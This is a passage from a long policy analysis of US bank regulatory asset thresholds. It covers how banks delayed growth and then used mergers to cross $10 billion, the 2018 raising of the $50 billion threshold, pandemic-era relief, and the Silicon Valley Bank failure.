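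The study found the same response outside the 2008 crisis and among many more banks, which makes it more plausible that banks near $10 billion also slowed their lending. But it is a poor guide to how much borrowers lost at that threshold. A bank with $240 million in assets may be one of a few lenders in its county, while a company that borrows from a $9.9 billion bank can usually approach several others. The Community Reinvestment Act also tests lending itself, so a bank's efforts to avoid those tests can change which loans it approves. A regional bank protecting its debit card income has no similar reason to reject a particular group of borrowers.

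## How mergers were delayed and then used to cross $10 billion

Most of the banks that crossed $10 billion after the Dodd-Frank Act did so by buying other banks. The investment bank Sandler O'Neill counted 44 that crossed between 2010 and mid-June 2017, according to Bank Director. Only five did so through their own growth, while 17 made one relatively large purchase and 13 made a series of smaller ones. The other nine "sold their way to a higher threshold," which presumably means they merged into a larger bank.

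### Why a bank would wait and then buy

Allison Nicoletti, an accounting professor at the Wharton School, explained the incentive in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business publication. Crossing $10 billion brings fixed costs, and an acquisition lets a bank spread them over more income-earning assets. Suppose a bank earns $1 million a year on each $100 million of assets, and the duties above $10 billion would cost it $5 million a year:

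| Assets | Yearly income before the duties | Cost of the duties | Cost as a share of income | Income after the duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9.9 billion | $99 million | None | None | $99 million |
| $10.1 billion | $101 million | $5 million | 5.0% | $96 million |
| $13 billion | $130 million | $5 million | 3.8% | $125 million |

If the bank grows from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion, it loses $3 million a year. If it instead buys a bank with $3.1 billion in assets, its income rises by $26 million a year before financing costs of $23 million, for a net gain of $3 million a year.

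If finding a seller, agreeing on a price and getting regulators' approval take two years, the bank earns $6 million more by staying at $9.9 billion until the deal closes than by growing to $10.1 billion right away.

Because the debit cap depends on a bank's assets at year-end, delaying a merger by a few days can postpone the cap by a year. If a merger took a bank past $10 billion on December 30, 2014, the cap would apply from July 1, 2015, but closing the merger on January 2, 2015 would postpone the cap until July 1, 2016. For Old National, the extra year of full debit fees was worth $8 million to $12 million.

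Mergers spread compliance costs better than they spread lost debit fees. Affiliates' assets count toward the fee cap's threshold, so the acquired bank's cards lose their exemption too. If $4 million of the $5 million in the example were lost debit fees, and the acquired bank had a similar card business, the total cost at $13 billion in assets would be about $6.1 million, or 4.7% of income, only slightly less than the 5% at $10.1 billion. Buying a commercial lender with few cardholders would spread the costs better.

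A bank that passed up deals while it was below $10 billion can start making them again after it crosses, because another acquisition no longer triggers the cost of stress tests. That cost is fixed, so it gives the bank no direct reason to keep buying.

### Slower growth below the threshold and more acquisitions around it

*Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2022) tests whether banks delayed mergers as they approached $10 billion in assets and then used mergers to cross that threshold. It compares 2003 to 2008 with 2011 to 2016 using difference-in-differences, with different groups of banks for each question.

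| Question | Banks near the threshold | Comparison banks |
|---|---|---|
| Did deposits grow more slowly? | $8 billion to $10 billion | $6 billion to $8 billion and $10 billion to $15 billion |
| Did banks make more acquisitions? | $9 billion to $12 billion | $6 billion to $9 billion and $12 billion to $15 billion |

Ballew and colleagues sorted banks again each quarter, so a bank changed groups as it grew. Banks with $9 billion to $10 billion in assets count as near the threshold in both tests. The researchers argue that such a bank holds back until it is ready to cross. They do not claim that it limits its deposits and makes acquisitions at the same time.

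After the Act, banks grew more slowly as they approached $10 billion and faster as they crossed it. They slowed their growth mainly by taking in deposits more slowly. The evidence for this method is statistical, and none of the bankers quoted by Haslett and her co-authors mentioned it. Ballew and colleagues found no sign that these banks cut branches relative to the comparison group, so they probably limited deposits in other ways, such as paying less interest.

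Ballew and colleagues found that banks sped up their growth mainly by making more acquisitions, rather than by quickly attracting deposits and making more loans. Their data exclude government-assisted deals, so assisted sales of failed banks cannot account for the increase in acquisitions.

The banks they bought were larger relative to the buyer, and riskier. Ballew and colleagues measured risk with a z-score, which compares a bank's cushion against losses with how much its profits vary:

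z-score = (return on assets + capital as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

A bank with a 1% return, 9% capital and a standard deviation of returns of 0.5% has a z-score of 20. If its returns varied twice as much, its score would be 10, and a run of bad years would be more likely to use up its capital. For each acquired bank, the standard deviation covers the three years before the deal was announced. A bank that needs a large acquisition has fewer sellers to choose from, which may be why it accepts a riskier one. But the score describes the acquired bank before the sale, and that bank could become safer under a stronger owner.

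Banks also earned a lower return on assets while they tried to stay below the threshold, and their holdings of securities grew more slowly. The lower return is surprising because securities usually earn less than loans, so holding fewer of them should raise a bank's average return. Alvero and colleagues' model also implies that a bank earns more per dollar of assets when it limits its size, because it can pay depositors less. The cost of preparing for the duties may explain the lower return. First Interstate was already spending on compliance when it had $8.48 billion in assets, and such spending reduces return on assets more when assets are growing slowly.

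Earlier versions of the research focused on mergers. *Bright Lines*, a 2018 policy brief by Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew, reported that banks approaching $10 billion were more likely to make acquisitions than similar banks before the Act, paid more for them and bought bigger banks. The higher prices suggest that buyers wanted these deals more than before and that sellers received part of the benefit. The abstract of the 2022 paper does not mention the higher prices and describes a slowdown followed by acquisitions.

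### How robust the results are

The comparison groups could exaggerate both results. In the deposit test, they include banks that had just crossed $10 billion, and the deposits those banks gained through mergers would make growth below the threshold look slow. In the acquisition test, they include banks with $8 billion to $9 billion in assets that may have been avoiding deals. Ballew and colleagues repeated the analysis with only smaller, unregulated banks as the comparison and reached similar conclusions. This largely resolves the problem in the deposit test, but less so in the acquisition test, because some of the smaller banks may also have been avoiding deals.

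The results were also similar when the earlier period ended in 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis, and when the sample was widened to banks with $4 billion to $17 billion in assets.

The results are weaker when each bank is compared with itself over time. Adding bank fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between banks, barely changed the size of the estimates but made them statistically insignificant. Ballew and colleagues point out that some banks appear only before or only after the Act, so this test has little power. Still, their significant results depend on comparing different banks, and banks of different sizes may also differ in management or markets.

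### Banks that bought their way past a threshold

Old National delayed crossing the $10 billion threshold by selling assets before the end of 2013. It then used acquisitions to get well past it, growing from $9.65 billion in assets in late 2013 to $11.18 billion by September 2014.

United Community Banks went from just under $10 billion to just over it in 2016 by buying Tidelands Bancshares, according to Bank Director. That left it with about $12 million a year in added costs and little extra income to cover them. Its chief executive, Jimmy Tallent, said the cost had made him more interested in further deals because a bank past the threshold wants more earning assets and economies of scale. He said that if Congress raised the threshold, the bank would probably feel less pressure to buy other banks.

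Tallent's account supports the argument about spreading costs, although his bank would pay for stress tests whether or not it made another acquisition. He may have meant that the bank had already taken on the costs of being larger and should make use of them. Shareholders might also judge a bank by its costs relative to its income, which gives managers a reason to spread those costs even if this does not make a particular acquisition more profitable.

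Some banks near $10 billion are still looking for acquisitions large enough to take them well past the threshold, according to IntraFi's *Banks Manage the $10B Threshold as Loan Growth Strengthens*, a note based on S&P Global's reporting in 2026.

### How much of the growth came from mergers

Marsh and Jacobs measured how much mergers contributed to growth at banks that had less than $10 billion in assets in mid-2010 and were still operating at the end of 2024. They excluded the effect of a merger by comparing the combined bank's assets with the two banks' total assets before the merger.

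| Size at the end of 2024 | Median yearly growth | Median yearly growth excluding mergers |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed below $10 billion | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Crossed $10 billion but not $50 billion (57 banks) | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| Crossed $50 billion (4 banks) | 17% | About 7% |

Excluding mergers, the 57 banks grew only slightly faster than the banks that stayed below the threshold. A bank growing at 9.9% a year could have started with about $2.5 billion in mid-2010 and reached $10 billion by the end of 2024. At 4.6% a year, it would have needed to start with about $5.2 billion.

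These figures do not prove that the threshold caused the mergers. Banks that already had $10 billion to $100 billion in assets in 2010, and so had no $10 billion threshold left to cross, also relied on mergers. Acquisitions added 1.5 to 3 percentage points a year to their growth. They added more than 5 points for the 57 banks, but those banks are in that group because they grew a lot, and acquisitions are the fastest way to grow.

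### Delay was more common than permanent avoidance

Ballew and colleagues found that of the 93 banks that had reached $8 billion in assets at some point before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. The others might have put off the debit cap and the consumer bureau's examiners for a few years, but they eventually had to accept both.

The count probably includes some banks that were past $10 billion before the Act, since it covers any bank that had reached $8 billion before 2015. Those banks did not have to decide whether to cross, so three out of 93 would understate how often the others stayed below. Some banks also had little time to cross before the count ended in 2016. At 7.7% a year, the average growth rate in Alvero and colleagues' sample, a bank takes about three years to grow from $8 billion to $10 billion. A bank that reached $8 billion in late 2014 would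 have needed to grow almost 12% a year to cross by the end of 2016.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with Hou and Warusawitharana's data. They counted an average of 22.6 holding companies with $8 billion to $10 billion in assets between 2015 and 2017. If only three of the banks that reached $8 billion before 2015 were still in that range at the end of 2016, almost all the other companies in it must have entered in the previous two years. More likely, the two studies counted somewhat different companies.

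Even so, banks can bunch below $10 billion without any of them staying there for long. If banks normally take three years to grow from $8 billion to $10 billion and the threshold adds two more, that range will contain about two-thirds more banks at any time. New banks enter the range as others leave, so the excess remains even though every bank eventually crosses.

If a bank delays crossing $10 billion by two years, its customers get the benefit of federal consumer examinations two years late, but they would never get it if the bank stayed below the threshold. The bank may then cross through a large acquisition, which means combining two businesses while adjusting to a new regulator. If the acquired bank was also risky, the merged bank could be harder to supervise than one that had grown gradually.

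### The dispute over loans and securities

Bouwman and colleagues found that banks just below the threshold slowed their lending and charged more for loans. Ballew and colleagues found that the banks slowed the growth of their securities holdings instead. Slower lending would hurt borrowers much more, because a company cannot replace a bank loan as easily as a bank can sell a Treasury bond.

Part of the disagreement comes from which banks are compared. Ballew and colleagues report that Bouwman and colleagues found that, after the Act, loans at banks with $7 billion to $10 billion in assets grew more slowly than loans at smaller banks but faster than loans at larger ones. The Act may have slowed lending even more at the larger banks because they had to comply with it.

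The two teams also studied different loans. Bouwman and colleagues' evidence on interest rates comes from syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly, usually to a large company. Ballew and colleagues object that the largest banks dominate this market, so it may not represent what a bank with $9 billion in assets normally does. They made three checks of their own:

- They looked at new small-business loans that banks disclosed under the Community Reinvestment Act and found no change relative to the comparison banks.
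- They calculated each bank's average loan rate from its interest income and again found no relative change.
- They checked the rates that banks offered on small construction loans, with the same result.

The average loan rate is a weak test because it includes loans made years earlier. If a bank replaces a fifth of its loans each year and charges 0.25 percentage points more on the new ones, its average rate rises by 0.05 points in the first year. The advertised rates avoid this problem but cover only one type of loan. Neither test contradicts the finding that large companies paid more for syndicated loans.

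Besides their evidence on syndicated loans, Bouwman and colleagues found that risk-weighted assets grew more slowly. Smaller holdings of Treasury bonds cannot explain this, because Treasury bonds have a risk weight of zero. Slower growth in other securities could explain part of it, since some, such as corporate bonds, carry positive risk weights.

The named banks' actions partly support both sides. First Midwest planned to replace low-yielding securities with loans, as Ballew and colleagues would expect. Old National cut its investments but also sold leases and mortgages. For small businesses, the evidence favors Ballew and colleagues, who measured new lending directly. Large corporate borrowers may have paid more, but they can raise money elsewhere more easily than small businesses can.

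### How banks could slow down and buy more

*Bank regulatory size thresholds, merger and acquisition behavior, and small business lending* (Bindal, Bouwman and colleagues, 2020) shares three of its four authors with the 2018 study by Bouwman and colleagues, but the two papers appear to disagree about banks just below a threshold. Ballew and colleagues summarize the 2020 paper as concluding that thresholds encourage these banks to grow, and the 2018 paper as concluding that thresholds slow their growth.

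The same bank can delay mergers to stay below $10 billion and later use one to cross it. For example, a bank could grow at 2% a year for three years, from $9.3 billion to $9.87 billion, and then buy a bank with $3 billion in assets the following year. It would look like a bank avoiding the threshold for the first three years, but its growth over all four would average about 8.5% a year.

The acquisition can raise the number of acquisitions by banks below the threshold without adding to the growth researchers measure for that group. Merger records list the buyer with $9.87 billion in assets, so the deal counts as an acquisition by a bank below the threshold. But the quarterly balance sheets show the bank at $12.87 billion after the deal, outside the group whose growth the researchers are measuring.

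Bindal and colleagues distinguish banks above the threshold, which the duties affect directly, from banks that might cross it, which are affected indirectly. Ballew and colleagues think this is the wrong distinction, because a bank that has just crossed still has a reason to grow quickly and spread its costs, much like one about to cross. They instead group banks by how the Act changed their incentives, so their acquisition group runs from $9 billion to $12 billion. Their approach better fits the sequence of waiting and then buying, but it depends on whether they correctly identified the sizes at which incentives change.

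### Evidence that banks postponed deals

A rise in acquisitions after the Act does not prove that banks had postponed any. Banks near $10 billion might have decided in 2012 that they needed to be larger and started buying immediately, which would also have increased the number of deals. The counts from Sandler O'Neill and from Marsh and Jacobs have the same limitation, because they cover how banks crossed $10 billion, not when they would have crossed without the threshold.

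The slower deposit growth is better evidence of delay, especially since so few of the banks remained below $10 billion in 2016. Morgan and Yang's crossing test also suggests delay, because banks just below the threshold became about half as likely to spend the next year above it. But neither result identifies a particular merger that a bank put off, and a bank that slowed its deposit growth might not have been planning one.

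Bankers' own accounts link the threshold to merger decisions more directly. First Midwest's chief executive hoped to keep acquisitions away from year-ends. Robert Klingler, a lawyer who advised banks on mergers, told Bank Director that boards discussing an acquisition considered the threshold second, after strategy. In 2017 about a dozen banks with a history of acquisitions had between $9 billion and $10 billion in assets, including Banner at $9.9 billion and Glacier at $9.7 billion. But Congress was then considering higher thresholds, so some may have been waiting for the law to change rather than for a larger deal.

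Regulators may also have caused some of the delays. In Banking Exchange, Haslett and Clark quoted Kevin Fitzsimmons, an analyst at Sandler O'Neill, on a merger that was still awaiting the Federal Reserve's approval in December 2013. He thought the more likely reason was the Federal Reserve's "much more extensive and time-consuming" review, particularly for a deal that would take the combined bank over $10 billion. If he was right, the threshold still slowed the merger, but the bank did not choose to wait.

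Closing dates could help separate these explanations. A bank avoiding the debit cap would want to close a deal soon after December 31, while a slow review could end in any month. If deals that crossed $10 billion closed in January much more often than other bank mergers, that would be strong evidence of deliberate delay. This test would miss longer delays, such as a bank waiting three years for a larger acquisition.

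### Too few mergers to test at $50 billion

Ballew and colleagues did not run a separate test at $50 billion because banks near that threshold made only 25 acquisitions during the sample period. Dividing those deals between the years before and after the Act, and between banks near the threshold and a comparison group, would leave about six in each category, so one active buyer could change the result. Banks near $250 billion made only four acquisitions.

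New York Community Bancorp was holding its assets at around $49 billion, just below the $50 billion threshold, when it proposed to buy Astoria Financial, which had $15 billion in assets. The combined company would have had about $64 billion. The deal stalled in 2016, partly because regulators were concerned about New York Community's concentration of commercial real estate loans, according to Collyn Gilbert, an analyst who followed the company. The cost of the liquidity rules above $50 billion was another obstacle. Gilbert expected a higher threshold to make a deal much more likely, because the company would avoid that cost and could win approval more easily.

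## What happened after the $50 billion threshold was raised in 2018

In late 2017 some members of Congress thought the $50 billion threshold covered too many banks whose failure would not endanger the financial system. The Congressional Research Service, in *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017), looked for a better threshold but found no natural cutoff, because each large bank was only a little bigger than the next. One bill would have replaced the threshold with case-by-case decisions, and another would have exempted any bank whose capital reached 10% of its unweighted assets. In 2018 Congress instead chose higher thresholds and gave the Federal Reserve some discretion over banks between them.

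### What changed and what stayed at $10 billion

The 2018 Act, *Public Law 115–174*, became law on May 24, 2018. It made $250 billion the size at which the enhanced prudential standards apply automatically. Banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets no longer faced most of the standards. Those with $100 billion to $250 billion still faced the supervisory stress test, and the Federal Reserve could apply most of the other standards to them if that would promote financial stability or the bank's safety. At the time, five domestic banks were in the lower group and 11 were in the upper one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*.

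The change took effect immediately for holding companies with less than $100 billion in assets. For larger ones, it generally took effect 18 months later, according to the U.S. Code notes reproduced on CustomsMobile.

The Federal Reserve used its discretion in the tailoring framework, which it and the other bank regulators finished in 2019 and applied from 2020. The framework sorts large banks into four categories. Category IV starts at $100 billion in assets, Category III at $250 billion and Category II at $700 billion. Category I contains the global systemically important banks, the eight American banks whose failure could destabilize the world's financial system. The table, which mostly follows Labonte and Perkins, shows where each duty begins for a bank that qualifies on assets alone.

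| Duty | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debit interchange cap | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| CFPB examination | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Company-run stress test | Yearly from $10 billion | Every other year from $250 billion, yearly from $700 billion |
| Risk committee | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Chief risk officer | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Supervisory stress test | Yearly from $50 billion | Every other year from $100 billion, yearly from $250 billion |
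| Yearly capital plan | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Bank's own liquidity stress tests | $50 billion | $100 billion, with stricter versions from $250 billion |
| Minimum share of liquid assets | $50 billion | $250 billion |
| Resolution plan | Yearly from $50 billion | Every three years from $250 billion, every two years in Category I |
| Limit on exposure to any one counterparty | $50 billion | $250 billion |
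| Supplementary leverage ratio, which also counts off-balance-sheet items | $250 billion | $250 billion |
| Unrealized gains and losses on securities available for sale count toward capital | $250 billion | $700 billion |

Siedlarek and Wang describe the counterparty limit as applying in all four categories, while Labonte and Perkins list none for Category IV.

A bank's category also depends on measures other than total assets. A bank with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets moves up to Category III if it has more than $75 billion in nonbank assets, off-balance-sheet exposure or short-term wholesale funding, which is money borrowed briefly from financial markets. Northern Trust had only about $150 billion in assets but was in Category II because it had more than $75 billion in cross-border activity.

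National Law Review reported that the asset threshold for company-run stress tests rose from $10 billion to $250 billion. The main Dodd-Frank requirements that still took effect at $10 billion were the cap on debit card interchange fees and CFPB examination.

However, the 2018 Act also gave banks below $10 billion some new advantages. It exempted them from the Volcker Rule, a ban on trading for the bank's own profit, if their trading assets and liabilities were below 5% of total assets. It let them replace several capital requirements with a single ratio if they held enough capital, and it relaxed some mortgage rules for them. A bank crossing $10 billion after 2018 therefore avoided the cost of a stress test but lost these advantages. They were probably worth little to a lender that did no trading and made few mortgages.

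### Why removing a threshold is a stronger test

Congress raised the threshold in 2018, when the economy was growing, so the financial crisis does not complicate this comparison as it does the one around 2010. If something other than the rules had kept banks below $50 billion, such as weak demand for loans or a preference for round numbers, it would have had to end at about the same time as the rules.

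If banks were avoiding the rules, bunching after the 2018 change should fade at $50 billion, appear at $100 billion, where no Dodd-Frank duties had previously begun, and continue at $10 billion, where the debit cap remained. A general change in the banking industry would be unlikely to produce all three effects. Similar evidence of avoidance comes from 2005, when regulators lightened the community lending examinations at about $250 million in assets and the bunching there disappeared.

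The test at $250 billion is harder to interpret. Siedlarek and Wang treat it as a new threshold, but the supplementary leverage ratio and several other capital rules already began at that size. The tailoring framework raised the starting point for some duties from $50 billion to $250 billion, and for others from $250 billion to $700 billion. The years before 2020 therefore don't show how banks behaved without a threshold at $250 billion, and it is unclear how much more costly crossing it became.

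If banks were slow to grow after the threshold was raised, that would be only weak evidence against the view that the rules had kept them below $50 billion. A bank that had limited its growth for years may have needed time to find borrowers or a merger partner. Banks may also have responded before the law changed, since Congress had been debating it since at least 2017.

### Fewer banks just below $50 billion

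Siedlarek and Wang compared bank sizes from 2016 to 2019 with those from 2020 to 2023, using quarterly reports from holding companies and from banks without one. Among observations between $40 billion and $60 billion, the share below $50 billion fell from its earlier 75%, and the cumulative distribution of sizes no longer rose as steeply there.

Upward crossings of $50 billion also roughly doubled as a proportion of all banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Crossings are a useful measure because the size distribution alone does not show whether a bank grew past $50 billion or shrank below $40 billion and dropped out of the comparison.

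The earlier period includes seven quarter-ends after May 2018, when banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets were already exempt from most of the standards. If some of these banks responded quickly, the comparison understates the effect of removing the threshold.

Even so, these figures come from only a few banks. If New York Community Bancorp had filed sixteen quarterly reports showing assets just below $50 billion and then grown out of the range, the share below the threshold would have fallen noticeably even if no other bank had changed its plans. That would be evidence that the threshold had held back one bank, but not that it had held back many.

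### New clustering below $100 billion

Siedlarek and Wang found that banks with $80 billion to $120 billion in assets were spread fairly evenly across that range before the tailoring framework. Afterwards, the number of observations at around $90 billion rose sharply, and a larger share of banks was below $100 billion. They interpret this as bunching.

The cluster is a little too far below $100 billion to fit that interpretation well. Banks that avoided the $10 billion threshold had $9.8 billion or $9.9 billion in assets, but a bank with $90 billion is 10% below the $100 billion threshold. Labonte and Perkins counted only one insured bank between $95 billion and $100 billion at the end of 2020, and its parent company already had more than $125 billion, so the bank was not keeping the group below the threshold. A bank might reasonably keep a larger margin after watching deposits surge in 2020,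 since it cannot easily turn away customers' money. But banks could also have reached $90 billion without trying to stay below $100 billion.

The Congressional Research Service's list for June 2017 helps to show how this might happen. Only three companies had between $80 billion and $120 billion in assets:

- Huntington, with $101 billion
- Discover, with $94 billion
- BBVA Compass, with $87 billion

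Comerica, with $72 billion, was below that range, and 25% growth would have taken it to $90 billion. If four companies were in the range for all sixteen quarters of the later period, one that stayed near $90 billion would account for a quarter of the observations. A few banks that grew from about $70 billion during the pandemic could therefore have created the cluster, whether or not the $100 billion threshold then stopped them from growing further.

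The change may also look larger than it was because banks were spread evenly across the range earlier. Larger banks are scarcer, so even without a threshold, about 60% of the banks between $80 billion and $120 billion should be below $100 billion. Only about half were in the earlier period, so some of the increase could be a return to the usual pattern.

At $250 billion the change was in the same direction but smaller. Almost three-quarters of the observations were already below $250 billion before the framework, which Siedlarek and Wang attribute to the scarcity of very large banks. Scarcity may not fully explain this share, because it would put only about 60% of observations below the threshold in a range extending 20% either side of it. The capital rules that already began at $250 billion could explain some of the difference, although with so few banks it could also be chance.

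Siedlarek and Wang suggest that the effect was stronger at $100 billion because a bank crossing that threshold faces new kinds of requirements, including supervisory stress tests and liquidity rules. At $250 billion, it mostly faces stricter or more frequent versions of requirements it already has. The countercyclical capital buffer, which lets regulators require more capital when risks are building up, does begin at $250 billion, but US regulators have never activated it. The explanation is plausible because the Federal Reserve uses stress test results to set part of a bank's capital requirement, so a bank crossing $100 billion may have to raise capital as well as hire staff.

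The framework also has a threshold at $700 billion, but only six banks had between $600 billion and $800 billion in assets from 2020 to 2023, too few for a useful comparison.

### What the crossing counts can show

| Threshold | Upward crossings before the framework | Upward crossings after |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | — | Roughly twice the earlier rate |
| $100 billion | 4 | 5 |
| $250 billion | 2 | 4 |

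Siedlarek and Wang conclude that the new thresholds did not prevent banks from growing, and the counts support that. The counts are much less useful for judging whether the thresholds slowed growth. If banks had been equally likely to cross $250 billion in both periods, six crossings would still have split 4–2 or more unevenly about 69% of the time.

Outside events should have pushed the counts up after 2020. The government sent large payments to households and businesses during the pandemic, and much of that money ended up in bank deposits. Inflation then increased the dollar value of loans and deposits. If prices rise by 20%, a bank with $42 billion in assets can pass $50 billion without growing in real terms.

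These events affected banks near every threshold, so comparing thresholds removes some of their influence. Crossings doubled at $50 billion, where most of the duties no longer applied, and barely increased at $100 billion, where new ones had been added, as one would expect if the rules mattered. But crossings also doubled at $250 billion, where substantial duties remained, which makes the doubling at $50 billion weaker evidence that the rules mattered. There were only two crossings at $250 billion in the first period and four in the second, too few to show which comparison is the better guide.

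The increase in the number of banks crossing $50 billion probably reflects both the change in the law and the rapid growth in deposits. The change in the law better explains why banks no longer clustered below $50 billion. Deposit growth could have pushed more banks over the threshold without reducing the share just below it, because it would also have lifted some smaller banks to $45 billion or $49 billion.

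### What happened to the estimated costs

Alvero and colleagues repeated their cost estimate, which they infer from the amount of bunching, using data from the second quarter of 2018 to the end of 2019. The data end before the pandemic, so the deposit surge and later inflation could not have affected the result.

| | $10 billion threshold | $50 billion threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before the 2018 Act, as a share of profit | 0.405% | 0.106% |
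| Cost after it | 0.219% | 0.003% |
| Standard error after it | 0.095% | 0.012% |
| Marginal bank's undistorted size after it | $10.701 billion | $50.138 billion |
| Standard error of that size | $0.159 billion | $3.707 billion |

The estimated cost at $50 billion fell almost to zero. Its small standard error understates the uncertainty, as in the placebo test at $10 billion, and the standard error of the marginal bank's size is a better guide. If that bank's undistorted size were one standard error higher, at about $53.8 billion, the implied cost would be 0.26% of profit, more than double the estimate from before the Act. The result is consistent with the bunching having disappeared, but it does not rule out a substantial remaining cost.

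The estimated cost at the $10 billion threshold fell by almost half, from about $660,000 a year to $350,000 for a bank with $10 billion in assets that earns 1.6% on them. Taken literally, the drop implies that the stress test and risk committee had accounted for almost half of the cost, and the debit cap and CFPB examination for the rest.

That division is hard to believe, because banks expected to lose so much debit income and the 2018 Act restored none of it. If lost fees were the main reason to stay below $10 billion, removing the stress test should have reduced the bunching only slightly.

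The decline may be due to chance. The gap between the two estimates is 0.19 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.12 points if the estimates are independent. The 95% range runs from an increase of 0.04 points to a fall of 0.41 points, which would eliminate the entire cost. The true range is wider because Alvero and colleagues had so little data after the Act that they reused two of the model's settings from the earlier period, and because the same banks again appear in the data quarter after quarter.

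Banks' expectations could also have contributed. Some of the banks just below $10 billion in 2017 may have been waiting to see whether Congress would move the thresholds for the debit cap or CFPB examination. Once the Act left both at $10 billion, they had no reason to wait, and some would have crossed even if the cost of crossing had hardly changed. In that case, the estimate of the lasting cost from before the Act would have been too high, because it was partly based on banks that were only waiting for Congress to decide.

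The remaining cost of 0.219% is more than two standard errors above zero, so banks still appear to have bunched at $10 billion after the stress test requirement ended. This is consistent with the evidence that the debit cap was a large part of why banks stayed small. But it does not show how much of the remaining cost came from the cap, because CFPB examination also began at $10 billion and the Act's new exemptions ended there.

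In Alvero and colleagues' simulation, the relief also halves the drop in total lending across the economy, from 0.065% to 0.032%.

### Banks that the pandemic pushed over a threshold

In 2020 many smaller banks grew quickly without planning to. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, banks made government-guaranteed loans that let small firms keep paying their workers. Lenders with less than $10 billion in assets made about 2.7 million of these loans, worth $233.7 billion. The loans counted as bank assets until borrowers repaid them or the government forgave them. Deposits grew too. Some small banks' assets rose by more than 25% in the first half of the year.

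Bank regulators estimated in *Temporary Asset Thresholds* (Federal Register, 2020) that by June 2020, 44 holding companies and 582 banks had crossed a threshold of $10 billion or less. Most had probably crossed one of the many thresholds below $10 billion, since more than two-thirds of American banks had less than $500 million in assets.

On December 2, 2020, the regulators issued an emergency rule that let a bank use its assets from the end of 2019 if they were lower than its current assets. Growth in 2020 or 2021 could not trigger new duties under the covered thresholds before January 1, 2022. The rule amended the debit fee regulation and several supervisory ones. A bank that grew from $9.5 billion at the end of 2019 to $11 billion at the end of 2020 would normally have become subject to the debit cap on July 1, 2021, but under the rule it was still exempt on that date.

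The regulators reasoned that a temporary increase in assets did not make a bank riskier, and that preparing for duties that might soon lapse would waste money. They also worried that banks approaching a threshold "may become reluctant to continue lending." They predicted this without measuring how many loans were at stake, but the prediction shows that they took the incentive seriously. Community Banking Connections' *Relief for Community Banking Organizations Experiencing Unexpected Asset Growth* explains that banks with lasting growth could also use the extra time to reduce their assets or prepare for the new duties.

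Some of the growth reversed, as at OFG in late 2021 when its Paycheck Protection Program loans ran off. Other growth was likely to last. Labonte and Perkins point out that the Federal Reserve's purchases of securities had also increased bank deposits, and that when it stopped buying securities after the 2008 crisis, it did not sell those it had bought. They suggest that temporary exemptions suit temporary growth, whereas lasting growth might call for permanent changes to the rules.

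Because of the relief, bank sizes around $10 billion in 2020 and 2021 are a poor measure of avoidance. Labonte and Perkins counted five banks between $9.5 billion and $10 billion at the end of 2019 and nine a year later. This increase is weaker evidence of bunching than it would be in another year, because a bank using its 2019 figure had less reason to stay just below $10 billion and the pandemic was pushing smaller banks into the range.

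Banks that already had $10 billion or more at the end of 2019 got no relief under this rule. The FDIC (2020) explained that smaller banks may have fewer resources to meet requirements they had not anticipated. Labonte and Perkins mention one company that was within 5% of the $250 billion threshold at the end of 2019 and exceeded it in 2020. It could not use its 2019 assets to postpone the requirements that apply above that threshold. The large-bank categories use a four-quarter average of assets, which would delay those requirements if the company's growth was sudden, but only a fall in its assets could prevent them.

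## Silicon Valley Bank and the dispute over raising the thresholds again

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology start-ups and their investors, also saw its deposits surge during the pandemic. Its parent company had $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and three times as much two years later. The bank failed on March 10, 2023. Critics of the 2018 Act blamed the higher thresholds, while supporters blamed the bank's managers and the examiners who had failed to stop them.

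### How the bank outgrew its rules

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the failure in April 2023. It compared the rules the company faced with those that would have applied without the 2018 and 2019 changes.

| Date | Assets | Rules in force | Under the pre-2018 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | $51 billion | Four-quarter average still below $50 billion | The same |
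| End of 2018 | $57 billion | Exempt from most enhanced standards | Enhanced standards begin |
| End of 2019 | $71 billion | Still exempt, supervised as a regional bank | Enhanced standards |
| End of 2020 | $116 billion | Four-quarter average still below $100 billion | Enhanced standards |
| End of 2021 | $211 billion | Category IV since the middle of the year, with time to comply | Enhanced standards |
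| End of 2022 | $212 billion | Category IV, first supervisory stress test due in 2024 | Supervisory stress tests already under way |

Congress removed most of the enhanced standards the same year they would have begun to apply to the company. In 2015, when the company had about $40 billion in assets, its chief executive, Greg Becker, told a Senate committee that a bank like his posed no systemic risk and that the $50 billion threshold should rise.

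The bank put much of its new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and the start-ups began drawing down their deposits. On March 8, 2023, the company announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on March 10, before depositors could withdraw the additional $100 billion it expected to lose that day.

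Michael Barr later argued that many of the bank's risks built up while it was still below $100 billion, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives. He wanted supervision of fast-growing banks to tighten "on a gradual slope and not a cliff." But the bonds that caused most of the damage came later. The company's "held to maturity" bonds, which accounting rules let a bank value at cost, grew from about $17 billion at the end of 2020 to about $98 billion a year later, by which time its assets had passed $100 billion. The four-quarter average and the time allowed for compliance delayed the stricter rules during the year when the bank took on most of this risk, so lowering the threshold was not the only way to apply those rules to the bank sooner.

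### The case that the changes weakened supervision

The review listed the bank's management as the first cause, but it also blamed the Federal Reserve. Under the old rules, the company would have faced stricter liquidity requirements and earlier stress tests, and had to prepare for them while it was much smaller. Instead, it moved in 2021 from a team that supervised regional banks to one that supervised large banks, and did not receive its first ratings from the new team until August 2022.

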